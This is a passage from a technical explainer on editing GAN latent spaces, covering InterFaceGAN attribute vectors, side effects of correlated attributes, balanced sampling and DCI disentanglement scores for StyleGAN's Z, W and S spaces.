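These correlations are only estimates. The released program sets the cut-off between the two labels halfway between the highest and lowest scores, so one unusual image can shift it, and the even split may not hold. Accuracy is also hard to interpret for a rare attribute. If one face in ten had glasses, a program that always answered "no glasses" would be right 90% of the time.

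Shen and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes in labelling ambiguous faces may explain the low accuracy they found for hyperplanes in StyleGAN's Z space. Labelling mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because hyperplanes in W were much more accurate on the full set with the same classifier.

#### Why a poor linear fit can still give a useful edit

For a Gaussian code and any reasonably smooth score $f(z)$, a result known as Stein's identity says that

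$$\mathbb{E}[z f(z)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(z)].$$

The left side is the coefficients of the best linear fit to the score across random codes. The right side is the average slope of the score, which points in the direction where a small step raises the score most on average. The two are equal no matter how curved the score is, so a direction that predicts age only moderately well can still be the best single direction for making faces older. The support vector machine uses only extreme images, so its normal vector may not match this direction exactly, but it should be close if the curvature isn't lopsided.

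Stein's identity concerns averages, so an edit could make most faces older and a few younger. It applies to Gaussian codes but not to W, and it doesn't cover what else the edit changes.

Denton and colleagues moved codes along several attribute vectors and found that the average output of a smiling classifier changed roughly linearly. They also generated faces from codes on the line between pairs of smiling faces, and the classifier labelled 98% of them as smiling. The result for non-smiling faces was the same. A flat boundary would produce this pattern, since a line between two points on one side of a hyperplane never crosses it. *LARGE* (2021) reports that in StyleGAN, a code's distance from a hyperplane is approximately linear in the strength of the attribute, for example in the angle of the head. The approximation was good enough to predict such quantities for new photographs after calibration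 on a few labelled examples. Averages can hide bends in individual paths, so the attribute linearity score of Karmali and colleagues compares each path with its own straight line.

### Edits of one attribute and the limit on step size

The vectors changed all five attributes in both directions. Pose changed continuously, although the support vector machine was trained only on "left" and "right" labels. Progressive GAN could also generate near-profile faces and many faces with glasses, though both are rare in its training data.

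The longer paper measures the edits by scoring 2,000 faces before and after. In StyleGAN's W, the target attribute's score rose by 0.41 for glasses, the smallest increase, and by 0.54 for age, the largest. Much of the effect came from a few layers. Moving only the codes for the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all 18. Moving only those for the first two layers raised the pose score by 0.42, compared with 0.51 for all 18. The last ten layers barely affected any of the five attributes, which fits the earlier finding that they mainly control colour and texture.

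An edit can only go so far before the face turns into someone else's. For a Gaussian code, $n \cdot z = \sum_i n_i z_i$ is a sum of independent normal variables with total variance $\sum_i n_i^2 = 1$, so it is itself a standard normal variable. This is true in any number of dimensions. About 99.7% of codes lie within 3 units of a hyperplane through the origin, and fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 away. Even among 500,000 random codes, the expected number beyond 5 is only 0.3. (The general bound that Shen and colleagues prove is much weaker and guarantees only about 96% at this distance, but the normal distribution gives the figure directly.)

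Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well near the boundary, but moving a code beyond a certain region made the face no longer look like the same person. They took 5 as the threshold. This limit applies to the code's final position, so a code that starts at $-2$ can move 7 units before it reaches 5, while one that starts at 3 can move only 2.

Two random codes lie about 32 units apart, but 5 units from the boundary is too far because training included almost no codes that far along this one direction. Moving a code from the boundary to a distance of 5 turns it by only about 12 degrees as seen from the origin. It also lengthens the code from 22.6 to about 23.2, which is well within the normal range, so a check on the code's length would miss the problem.

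With very large steps, all faces converge because Progressive GAN, like StyleGAN, rescales each code to a common length. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction of $z + \alpha n$ approaches that of $n$, and eventually the original $z$ no longer affects the image. Shen and colleagues produced these extreme cases by giving the generator $n$ itself as input.

The face's identity starts to change long before that. The longer paper uses a face recognition network to compare faces before and after an edit, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less alike. In Progressive GAN, gender edits scored 0.61, age edits 0.53 and smile edits 0.24. In StyleGAN's W, the scores were 0.40, 0.28 and 0.21. Some of this change is unavoidable, since glasses or a turned head make anyone harder to recognise.

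The threshold of 5 has no special meaning in W, where codes aren't Gaussian and their spread differs between directions. A comparable limit in W would be a number of standard deviations of $n \cdot w$, measured on random codes. Shen and colleagues found that long moves worked better in W than in Z, but acknowledge that their method may fail over long distances because it assumes linearity.

### Repairing faulty images and editing photographs

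The same procedure works for properties other than facial features. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a hyperplane, and moved faulty faces along the "quality" vector. In their examples, the faults gradually disappeared. This suggests that bad images are not scattered at random among the codes, which agrees with the evidence from PPL. But they don't report how often the repair worked or how much of the original face it preserved. Moving along the vector might also make faces more typical.

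Editing a real photograph first requires inversion, which limited the results more than the vectors did. Progressive GAN reproduced photographs poorly, whether Shen and colleagues searched for a code by optimisation or trained an encoder to predict one. It tended to return a Western face for a photograph of an East Asian person. The vectors still changed age and gender in these inaccurate copies. StyleGAN did much better when they searched in W+ and moved the codes for all layers in the same direction. Optimisation took about three minutes per photograph and kept more detail, while an encoder took less than a tenth of a second.

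The longer paper also describes a way to edit photographs without inversion. Shen and colleagues used the vectors to generate 10,000 before-and-after pairs of faces for each attribute, then trained a separate network to turn one image into the other. The network successfully edited glasses and gender in photographs and preserved identity better than the encoder did. It did less well with smiles, which require the lips to move.

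Inversion remains an obstacle for newer generators. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) edits faces with StyleGAN3 to explain classifiers' decisions, and reports that some photographs have no good match in the latent space.

### Steering zoom, position and colour

Some edits don't need labels because a program can compute what the result should look like. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, used this to learn vectors for zoom, shift, rotation and colour. They generated an image, applied the edit to its pixels, and looked for the vector that best reproduced the edited image:

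$$n^* = \arg\min_n \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\left[\left\|G(z + \alpha n) - \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $n$ can have any length. Shifting an image leaves an empty strip along one side. The comparison ignores this strip, so the generator has to fill it in. When a shift moved a daisy down, BigGAN, a GAN that draws objects from 1,000 categories, added sky above it. Unlike a classifier's normal vector, this vector comes from directly testing how moving the code changes the image.

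The edits worked only over a limited range. FID rose once a vertical shift exceeded 150 pixels or a zoom exceeded eightfold, and larger steps either had no further effect or made the image unrealistic. The range also depended on the object. One colour vector turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training photographs, in which sports cars come in many colours but fire engines rarely do.

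To test this, they took 100 categories and measured how much each attribute varied in the training photographs, as a standard deviation. They then measured how far the average generated image moved between the largest step in one direction and the largest in the other. They kept steps small enough for the images to stay reasonably realistic, and used an object detector to measure size and position. The two quantities were positively correlated for every edit:

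| Edit | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 |
| Vertical shift | 0.39 |
| Zoom | 0.37 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.28 |

Zooming changed the size of robins, for instance, only a little, and changed the size of laptops, which vary more in size in the photographs, much more. All four correlations were statistically significant but moderate. Squaring them shows that variation in the training data accounts for 8% to 35% of the differences between categories. Paths that could change direction gave correlations from 0.49 to 0.60, though their images looked less realistic.

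An experiment with handwritten digits gives better evidence that the data cause the limit. Jahanian and colleagues trained one small GAN on ordinary digits and another on digits they had zoomed, shifted or rotated. The second GAN's edits came closer to the target images, and large steps no longer broke up the digits. Training the generator and the vector together reduced the error further. These methods did not work on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

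Edits can also go beyond the training data. When Jahanian and colleagues moved StyleGAN's codes along a colour vector in W, it produced green faces, although its training photographs contain none. The rest of the face could stay unchanged. But a colour edit in BigGAN could also turn a dormant volcano into an erupting one, and zooming in with Progressive GAN also altered the lighting.

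## Side effects: correlated attributes and non-orthogonal vectors

InterFaceGAN's vectors often changed more than the attribute they were fitted to. When Shen and colleagues made a Progressive GAN face older, it tended to become more masculine too, and adding glasses made faces both older and more masculine. Glasses are more common on older men than on young women in the training photographs, which may well explain these side effects. A vector can pick up this correlation even if the generator is able to generate a young woman with glasses.

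### Detecting an attribute and changing it alone

Suppose that every attribute score is linear in the code, and write all the scores together as

$$s = N^\top z,$$

where each column $n_i$ of $N$ is the normal vector for one attribute, with length 1. The vector $n_i$ is the best one for detecting attribute $i$, because the code's position along it gives the score exactly. It also raises that score fastest per unit of distance. But a move of $\alpha$ along $n_i$ changes every other score $j$ by

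$$\Delta s_j = \alpha\, n_i^\top n_j,$$

which is zero only if the two normal vectors are perpendicular.

Changing attribute $i$ alone requires a vector perpendicular to the normal vectors of all the other attributes. The most efficient such vector is $n_i$ minus its projection onto the span of the others. With two attributes, this is $n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$. Shen and colleagues call an edit along such a vector conditional manipulation.

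In Progressive GAN, they found cosines of 0.49 between the age and gender vectors, 0.38 between age and glasses, and 0.52 between gender and glasses. The vector for adding glasses without changing age or gender is then proportional to

$$n_{\text{glasses}} - 0.16\,n_{\text{age}} - 0.44\,n_{\text{gender}}.$$

The new glasses vector is only 16% shorter than the original, with a length of 0.84. After rescaling to length 1, it raises the glasses score 84% as much as the original for the same step size, so a step must be 19% longer to have the same effect. The required step length rises steeply when the two attribute vectors are nearly parallel. At a cosine of 0.95, only 0.31 of the length would remain, and the step would have to be 3.2 times as long, which could easily take the code outside the range the generator was trained on.

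The coefficients 0.16 and 0.44 are smaller than the cosines 0.38 and 0.52 because the age and gender vectors overlap. Subtracting the two projections separately would remove the overlap twice. The glasses edit would then lower the age score by 0.25 and the gender score by 0.19 per unit of the unscaled vector, making faces younger and more feminine.

To change one attribute alone, an editing vector has to be perpendicular to the other attributes' detecting vectors, so making the attribute vectors perpendicular to one another isn't the right goal. If age and gender are the only attributes and their detecting vectors have a cosine of 0.49, the vectors that change each one alone have a cosine of $-0.49$. These editing vectors give independent control even though they are about 119 degrees apart.

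Shen and colleagues aged a woman's face without making it masculine by projecting the gender direction out of the age vector. Projecting age and gender out of the glasses vector kept the glasses edit from changing either attribute, but the edit also blended some of the hair into the background. They suggested adding a background predictor as a further condition, since projection protects only attributes that have been measured.

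### Why cosines match correlations in Z

Shen and colleagues also measured how strongly the attribute scores were correlated across 500,000 generated images, and compared these correlations with the cosines.

| Attributes | Correlation in generated images | Cosine of normal vectors | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.42 | 0.49 | 61° |
| Age and glasses | 0.35 | 0.38 | 68° |
| Gender and glasses | 0.47 | 0.52 | 59° |

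The correlations between attributes were similar in the training photographs and the generated images. Pose and smile were almost uncorrelated with the other attributes, and their vectors were nearly perpendicular to those of the other attributes. Shen and colleagues concluded that InterFaceGAN captures both the attributes and the entanglement among them.

The linear model predicts this match in advance. The coordinates of a Gaussian code are independent with variance 1, so the covariance of the scores is

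$$\mathbb{E}[s s^\top] = N^\top\, \mathbb{E}[z z^\top]\, N = N^\top N,$$

and the correlation between scores $i$ and $j$ is exactly $n_i^\top n_j$. This holds at any angle. Attributes that vary independently have a correlation and a cosine of 0, and attributes that always change together have a correlation and a cosine of 1. Agreement between the two columns is therefore a test of whether the scores are linear, and says nothing about whether the generator can change one attribute without another.

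These angles are the tilt that uneven data cause in flat boundaries in Z, as explained earlier. Among random faces with a glasses score of $t$, the average code is $t\,n_{\text{glasses}}$, so moving along the glasses vector takes a face towards the average for faces with glasses, which are older and more often male than faces overall. Adding glasses while keeping the same person requires the projected vector.

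The close match is also not a clean test of linearity, because the linear model may not be the only reason for it. The accuracy of the hyperplanes suggested earlier that position along the normal vector has a correlation of about 0.73 with the age score, 0.89 with gender and 0.82 with glasses. If the unexplained parts of the scores were unrelated to one another, the correlations among generated images would be only about 0.32, 0.23 and 0.38, in the order of the table. These estimates are rough, but the measured values are higher, so the unexplained parts probably vary together. The features may curve in similar ways, or the classifier may make related errors, since one network predicts all the attributes.

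Conditional manipulation can still work in Z even if the attribute scores are nonlinear. By Stein's identity, the best linear fit to a score gives its average slope, so a small step perpendicular to that slope leaves the score unchanged on average.

Shen and colleagues compared scores before and after each edit and found that the side effects were not symmetric. In Progressive GAN, the age vector raised the glasses score by 0.08, while the glasses vector raised the age score by 0.19. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, but the side effects could still differ because glasses are rare and the classifier's scores behave like probabilities. If 2% of faces wear glasses, a shift of half a standard deviation towards glasses raises the share to only 6%. The same shift would raise an evenly split attribute from 50% to 69%.

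### Perpendicular vectors in W that still had side effects

In W, Shen and colleagues found that almost all the normal vectors were close to perpendicular, although the attributes were still correlated in the images. They took the small cosines as a sign that W is more disentangled than Z. But cosines mean something different in W, because its codes spread unequally in different directions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the codes, the correlation between two linear scores is

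$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{n_i^\top \Sigma\, n_j}{\sqrt{(n_i^\top \Sigma\, n_i)(n_j^\top \Sigma\, n_j)}}.$$

In Z, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and this reduces to the cosine. In W, attributes can be correlated even when their vectors are perpendicular. Suppose W has two coordinates, age and glasses, and the mapping network produces codes in which they have a correlation of 0.5. Older faces then have glasses more often, but moving a code along the first coordinate changes only age. Karras, Laine and Aila hoped W would make this kind of separate control possible.

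The class means would give a different vector in this example. Older faces have higher values on both coordinates, so the difference between the average old and young codes points along $(1, 0.5)$, and an edit along it would add glasses. The agreement between normal vectors and class means in Z therefore doesn't carry over to W.

In W, the age vector raised the glasses score by 0.20, even though its cosine with the glasses vector was close to zero. It raised the age score by 0.54 and the gender score by only 0.03. The glasses score rose more in Z, by 0.32, but projection could reduce that side effect. In W, projection barely changed the age vector because it was already nearly perpendicular to the glasses vector.

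Correlated codes can't explain this result. In the linear model, the side effect of a step is $\alpha\, n_i^\top n_j$, which doesn't depend on where the codes lie or on $\Sigma$. If the cosine is near zero and the glasses still appear, the fitted linear model incorrectly predicts the effect of moving a code.

The boundary for glasses may curve, so that a straight path towards older faces eventually crosses it. Shen and colleagues suspected that linear classifiers were inaccurate in W and proposed a non-linear one. In *SC2GAN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note that projection removes only linear relationships, so perpendicular vectors can still be entangled. *A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos* calls linear editing of facial attributes "a very strong and limiting hypothesis".

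The scores may also be close to linear, but with a lot of random error in the fitted vectors. Suppose that the true age and glasses vectors have a cosine of 0.38, and that 80% of each fitted vector's squared length is error in directions that affect neither attribute. The cosine between the fitted vectors would be only 0.08. An edit along the fitted age vector would be weak, but it would still change glasses by 0.38 for each unit of age. Such error is plausible because W has many directions that hardly alter the image. Fitting the age vector twice, on separate sets of codes, would test this. A wide angle between the two versions would suggest error, while nearly identical versions would suggest curvature.

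### Balancing the labelled codes

Doubinsky and colleagues addressed the problem by balancing their sample before fitting the vectors. In a random sample of Progressive GAN's images, most faces with glasses were older men and most faces without were young women. They therefore generated a million images, discarded those with a classifier confidence below 0.9, and drew their 1,000 codes about equally from 16 groups, one for each combination of the four attributes. They used the difference between the class means as the attribute vector.

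The table shows how the glasses vector changed three scores. The gender score rises as a face looks more masculine, and the age score falls as it looks older.

| Generator and space | Method | Glasses | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, Z | InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| Progressive GAN, Z | Conditional manipulation | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Progressive GAN, Z | Balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
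| StyleGAN, Z | InterFaceGAN | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Conditional manipulation | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Balanced sample | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| StyleGAN, W | InterFaceGAN | 0.51 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| StyleGAN, W | Balanced sample | 0.63 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

In Progressive GAN, the original glasses vector changed gender 87% as much as it changed glasses. Balancing cut this to 22%, and conditional manipulation to 37%. The generator was the same in all three cases, and it could add glasses while changing gender and age much less. This is strong evidence that most of the side effect came from the choice of vector.

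The class means of a balanced sample avoid side effects for a simple reason. Call the average codes with and without glasses $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. If the gender score is linear, an edit along their difference changes it by

$$n_{\text{gender}}^\top(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = \bar{s}^{\,+}_{\text{gender}} - \bar{s}^{\,-}_{\text{gender}},$$

the gap in average gender score between faces with glasses and faces without. Balancing closes this gap. The argument doesn't need Gaussian codes, so it holds in W as well as Z. It is only approximate in practice, because equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee equal average scores.

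Under the linear model in Z, balanced class means and conditional manipulation should give the same vector. Balancing on the four attributes shifts the average code only along the four normal vectors, and the projected vector is the only combination of these that changes glasses alone. This would explain why the two methods gave similar results. Balancing may have done better because it doesn't need an accurate normal vector for every other attribute.

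Fitting a hyperplane to the balanced sample works less well, as the linear model would lead us to expect. If the glasses label depends only on the side of a boundary, choosing equal numbers of men and women doesn't move that boundary, so its normal vector keeps the same side effects. In the 2022 version of their paper, Doubinsky and colleagues averaged the size of the change in the three other scores after a step of 2 units in Progressive GAN. For the glasses vector, it was 0.205 with a hyperplane fitted to a random sample, 0.118 with one fitted to a balanced sample, and 0.038 with balanced class means. The effect on glasses fell much less, from 0.386 to 0.326 to 0.286. Balancing did reduce the hyperplane vector's side effects, which wouldn't happen in a strictly linear model with plenty of data, so the boundary is probably curved or the fit uncertain.

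Doubinsky and colleagues were surprised to find that their balanced vectors were nearly perpendicular, and suggested that this might be necessary for independent control. Under the linear model it is not, since age and gender vectors 119 degrees apart could each change one attribute alone. Random error may partly explain why the vectors were nearly perpendicular. With 500 codes in each class, chance alone separates the two averages by about 1.4 units in 512 dimensions, while the real difference for an evenly split attribute is about 1.6 units, or somewhat more without the ambiguous faces. Errors this large pull cosines towards zero. They would also explain why larger samples gave stronger edits, because more of each vector's length then points in the right direction.

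But larger samples soon run out of rare combinations. With 10,000 codes, the average side effect of Progressive GAN's gender vector rose from 0.041 to 0.099. Reusing codes from the rarest groups brought it down to 0.035. The number of groups also doubles with each attribute, so balancing ten attributes would take 1,024 groups, more than there were codes in the original sample. Balancing covers only labelled attributes, and Doubinsky and colleagues warn that reusing a few rare faces can even strengthen a correlation with an unlabelled one.

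Balancing achieved less in W, where the original vectors already had smaller side effects. It did little to separate age from glasses, the pair that had troubled Shen and colleagues. In StyleGAN, the vector for making faces younger changed the glasses score by −0.11 before balancing and −0.09 after, while the age score changed by 0.20 both times. In StyleGAN2's W, balancing raised the age vector's average side effect from 0.021 to 0.055. If the glasses score were linear, a vector balanced for glasses should have left it nearly unchanged, so a badly chosen vector again seems not to fully explain the link between age and glasses in W.

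### Rare combinations in W

Chen and colleagues attribute the link to regions of W that contain few codes. They classified 500,000 StyleGAN2 images and found strong correlations between attributes, including age and glasses, as in FFHQ itself. Most codes for old faces produce faces with glasses, so a vector from the young codes to the old ones points toward a region where glasses are common. The few codes for old faces without glasses have little influence on its direction.

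They thought that choosing balanced samples from W didn't fully solve this. Rare combinations of attributes provide few codes, and those may lie too near the class boundary to shift it much. In their example, a vector fitted to a balanced sample also made the image unnaturally dark. They thought the vector pointed towards codes for which the generator had too little training.

SC2GAN creates the missing codes instead:

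1. Fit an age vector in W in the usual way, side effects included.
2. Apply it only to selected layers in W+, which tends to age a face without adding glasses.
3. Search W for a single code that reproduces the edited image.
4. Add these new codes to the original sample and fit the age vector again.

The last step returns to W because edits to a few layers are often too local. For example, ageing a child's face in W+ did not add sagging cheeks or drooping eyelids. The refitted vectors had smaller side effects for all the attributes tested, as measured by Attribute Dependency, which tracks how much other classifier scores change. This held for both InterFaceGAN's vectors and a method that follows a classifier's gradient.

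Chen and colleagues report that the W codes found in the third step faithfully reproduced the edited images, including rare combinations such as men with lipstick. The generator can therefore generate these faces from a single W code, even though random sampling seldom produces them. The paper gives examples but no reconstruction errors, so it is unclear how often the search succeeds. The method also depends on W+ edits that already separate the two attributes. If no choice of layers separates them, the method has no corrected images to learn from.

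Chen and colleagues also argue that projection fails for strongly correlated attributes because it removes the target attribute along with the side effect. The cosines that Shen and colleagues measured in Progressive GAN are far too small to cause this, since the glasses vector kept 84% of its length after projection. The objection applies to attributes whose vectors are almost parallel, as those for lipstick and heavy make-up might be.

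### Data, classifier or generator

A measured side effect can have several causes, and the classifier's scores alone can't distinguish between them. Attributes may occur together in the training photographs, the classifier may mistake one attribute for another, or the generator may be unable to change them separately. Doubinsky and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the photographs used to train the GAN, but acknowledge that biased classifiers would affect both the labels used to fit a vector and the scores used to evaluate it.

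Human labels are the best check on the data because they don't depend on the classifier, but while CelebA has them, FFHQ doesn't. Shen and colleagues found that smiling and gender were uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ. They used the same classifier for both, which suggests that the datasets really differ, although the classifier's mistakes might also differ between them. The cleanest experiment would be to train the same GAN twice, once on the original photographs and once on photographs resampled to remove the correlation. If a side effect disappeared in the second GAN, it would have come from the data.

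Comparing yes-or-no attribute labels in real and generated images can mislead. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) measured how the frequency of each attribute differed between real and generated images, and found larger changes for attributes whose classifier boundary falls where images are densely packed. A slight shift in classifier scores then moves many images across the boundary. For an attribute such as age, where many faces fall between young and old, a generator could appear to have changed the data's correlations even though the scores barely moved. Comparing whole distributions of scores avoids this problem.

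Checking the classifier requires images in which one attribute has changed and the other is known to be unchanged. One could digitally add glasses to photographs and see whether the age score rises. Any increase is the classifier's error, because the people's ages are the same in both versions. Doubinsky and colleagues required a classifier accuracy above 80%, which still allows errors of this kind.

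Such an error would make conditional manipulation harmful. Suppose the classifier adds two years to the age of anyone with glasses. A vector that adds glasses and keeps the classifier's age score constant would have to make the face about two years younger. This would introduce a real side effect that the same classifier would measure as zero, though people comparing the images before and after the edit might notice it.

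The generator is the likely cause only if the side effect persists with better vectors and a reliable classifier. A single failed vector is weak evidence, since balancing removed most of the effect of glasses on gender in Z without any change to the generator. Finding one latent code for the missing combination, with a search like SC2GAN's, would show that the generator can produce it, but not that every face can be moved there along a straight path.

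Some side effects make an edit more natural. Smiling narrows the eyes, so a smile vector that left the eyes unchanged would score better on side effects but produce a less natural smile. Eyes can be narrow without a smile, however, so a vector for narrow eyes should not change the mouth. In StyleGAN3's W, InterFaceGAN's vector for narrow eyes also affected smiling. After Doubinsky and colleagues balanced the sample for smiles, the vector's average side effect fell from 0.120 to 0.055 and its effect on the eyes grew from 0.196 to 0.245.

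## Disentanglement measured coordinate by coordinate

An attribute vector usually mixes all the coordinates of a code. Coordinate matching, the strictest sense of disentanglement, requires a single coordinate for each feature. Neither PPL nor linear separability can show whether W meets this requirement, because both stay the same when the coordinates of W are mixed.

### Mixing the coordinates of W

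Let $A$ be any invertible 512 × 512 matrix. If we replace the mapping network with $f'(z) = Af(z)$ and the synthesis network with $g'(w) = g(A^{-1}w)$, the two matrices cancel, so every $z$ still gives the same image. The synthesis network can absorb $A^{-1}$ because $w$ enters it only through affine maps.

PPL follows straight lines in W, and a matrix turns straight lines into straight lines:

$$(1-t)\,Af(z_1) + t\,Af(z_2) = A\left[(1-t)f(z_1) + tf(z_2)\right]$$

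Applying $g'$ to the left side gives the same image as applying $g$ to the expression in brackets. PPL therefore compares the same pairs of images, and the score is unchanged.

For separability, take a hyperplane $n \cdot w + b = 0$ in the original space. Since

$$n \cdot w + b = (A^{-\top}n)\cdot(Aw) + b,$$

the hyperplane with normal vector $A^{-\top}n$ divides the mixed codes exactly as the old one divided the original codes. A support vector machine might choose a slightly different hyperplane after mixing, because its margin depends on distances, but every separation that was possible before is still possible.

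Suppose, for example, that W has only two coordinates, smile and age. Replace them with their sum and difference:

$$u_1 = \text{smile} + \text{age}, \qquad u_2 = \text{smile} - \text{age}$$

The only loss is that single coordinates no longer correspond to single features, so changing $u_1$ alone now alters both. PPL is unchanged, and the line $u_1 + u_2 = 0$ separates smiling from unsmiling faces as well as the old boundary did. The features can still be controlled independently, because raising $u_1$ and $u_2$ by equal amounts adds a smile without changing age.

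### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores, now known as DCI, to measure what mixing destroys. Computing them starts with training a predictor for each of $K$ attributes from the $L$ coordinates of the code and recording how much each coordinate contributes. These contributions form a table of importances $R_{ij} \ge 0$ for coordinate $i$ and attribute $j$. With a linear predictor, $R_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' decisions that use the coordinate.

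Disentanglement measures whether a coordinate matters for only one attribute. Dividing each row of the table by its total gives $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$, and the coordinate's score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate helps predict only one attribute and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The overall score $D$ is the average of these scores weighted by each coordinate's total importance, so coordinates that predict nothing hardly count.

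Completeness measures whether an attribute depends on only one coordinate. It uses the columns instead, with $Q_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{kj}$:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} Q_{ij}\log_L Q_{ij}$$

Informativeness is how accurately the whole code predicts the attributes.

In the example, the original coordinates each predict one feature, so the importance table is the identity matrix and $D = C = 1$. After mixing, the predictors have to undo the sum and difference:

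$$\text{smile} = \tfrac{1}{2}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2, \qquad \text{age} = \tfrac{1}{2}u_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_2$$

If smile and age are independent and vary equally, all four importances are ½. Each coordinate then scores $1 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 0$. Disentanglement and completeness both fall from 1 to 0, while informativeness remains perfect.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) make the same point about linear mixtures in general in *DCI-ES*, and add a score called explicitness, which is high if a very simple predictor is enough to recover the factors. If informativeness and explicitness are perfect with a linear predictor, the coordinates match the true factors only up to an invertible linear transformation, which also leaves PPL unchanged. If disentanglement and completeness are perfect too, and there are as many coordinates as factors, the coordinates can differ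 from the factors only in order and sign.

### Scores for Z, W and S

Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on computer-drawn teapots whose colour and orientation they had set themselves. Wu and colleagues adapted the method to a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, using attribute classifiers because the factors were not known. They generated images from 500,000 codes and scored them with the 40 CelebA classifiers. They dropped nine attributes, including baldness and moustaches, that were too rare or too common in the images, which left 31. For each of these, they kept the 2% of images with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, then used half of those images to train the predictors and the other half to test them.

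The last two columns of the table convert the scores into the number of attributes a coordinate would affect and the number of coordinates an attribute would depend on, if importance were shared equally among them.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Attributes per coordinate | Coordinates per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 10.7 | 138 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 4.9 | 15 |
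| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 3 |

S comes closest to one coordinate per attribute, but the typical channel still predicts more than two attributes.

Low scores in Z are expected because rotating a Gaussian code gives another Gaussian code, so nothing in training favors lining up features with the coordinate axes. Even with no alignment, the scores would not be zero. If every attribute depended on all the coordinates with random Gaussian weights, and importance were the squared weight, disentanglement would be about 0.2 and completeness about 0.1. Eastwood and Williams warn that if the true factors themselves have a distribution that looks the same in every direction, a model can recover them only up to a rotation, and disentanglement and completeness are then no longer valid.

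W's coordinates could be mixed just as freely, so its score of 0.54 is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues did not report recalculating the scores after rotating W at random. A large drop would have shown that W's score depends on its original axes.

In S, by contrast, each coordinate scales one feature map, so the architecture fixes the axes. Wu and colleagues attribute S's better scores to this. A coordinate of W, or of one layer's code in W+, affects every channel in at least one layer.

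#### S as a set of directions in W

S contains no extra information about an ordinary image. Its styles are an affine function of $w$, so $s = Bw + c$ for a fixed matrix $B$ and vector $c$. Any hyperplane in S therefore corresponds to one in W:

$$n \cdot s + b = (B^\top n)\cdot w + (n \cdot c + b)$$

A single channel of S is $s_i = b_i \cdot w + c_i$, where $b_i$ is a row of $B$, so it gives the code's position along one fixed direction in W. The advantage of S on ordinary samples therefore comes from the choice of coordinates, because some of its 9,088 directions match attributes better than W's 512 axes do.

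Some of the 9,088 directions could match an attribute vector by chance, but probably not closely enough to explain the result for S. If W spread equally in all 512 dimensions, the best of 9,088 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.18 with a given attribute vector. W does not spread equally, so the best random match could be somewhat closer.

The size of S also raises its completeness score, because completeness uses a logarithm whose base is the number of coordinates. An attribute that depends equally on 15 coordinates scores 0.57 in a code of 512 numbers and 0.70 in a code of 9,088. This alone could account for a little under half of the completeness gap between W and S. Attributes also tend to be easier to read from larger codes. When Eastwood and colleagues increased the code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, from 10 numbers to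 500, explicitness rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

Wu and colleagues also compared S with W+, which is slightly larger. They built each W+ code from 18 unrelated W codes, one per layer. On 25 attributes, S scored 0.63 for disentanglement and 0.81 for completeness, against 0.54 and 0.64 for W+, so size alone can't explain S's higher scores. However, the W+ codes produced less natural images, on which the classifiers may not work properly.

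All these scores are also hard to apply to ordinary faces, because they were measured on images selected as extreme. As with InterFaceGAN's hyperplanes, a direction only moderately correlated with an attribute can sort such extremes almost perfectly. One or two coordinates may then be enough to predict an attribute that depends on many, which would raise completeness. The ranking of the spaces is more reliable than the scores themselves, because the same selection applies to every space.

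#### The same test on StyleGAN3

Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurement on two StyleGAN3 generators in *Third Time's the Charm?*. One was trained on faces centred and turned upright, as in the usual FFHQ images, and the other on faces in their original positions.

| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, aligned faces | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
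| StyleGAN3, aligned faces | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned faces | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned faces | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned faces | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned faces | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The three spaces ranked in the same order as in StyleGAN2, although W scored lower. S in the aligned generator had better disentanglement than in StyleGAN2 but worse completeness, equivalent to about nine channels per attribute instead of three.

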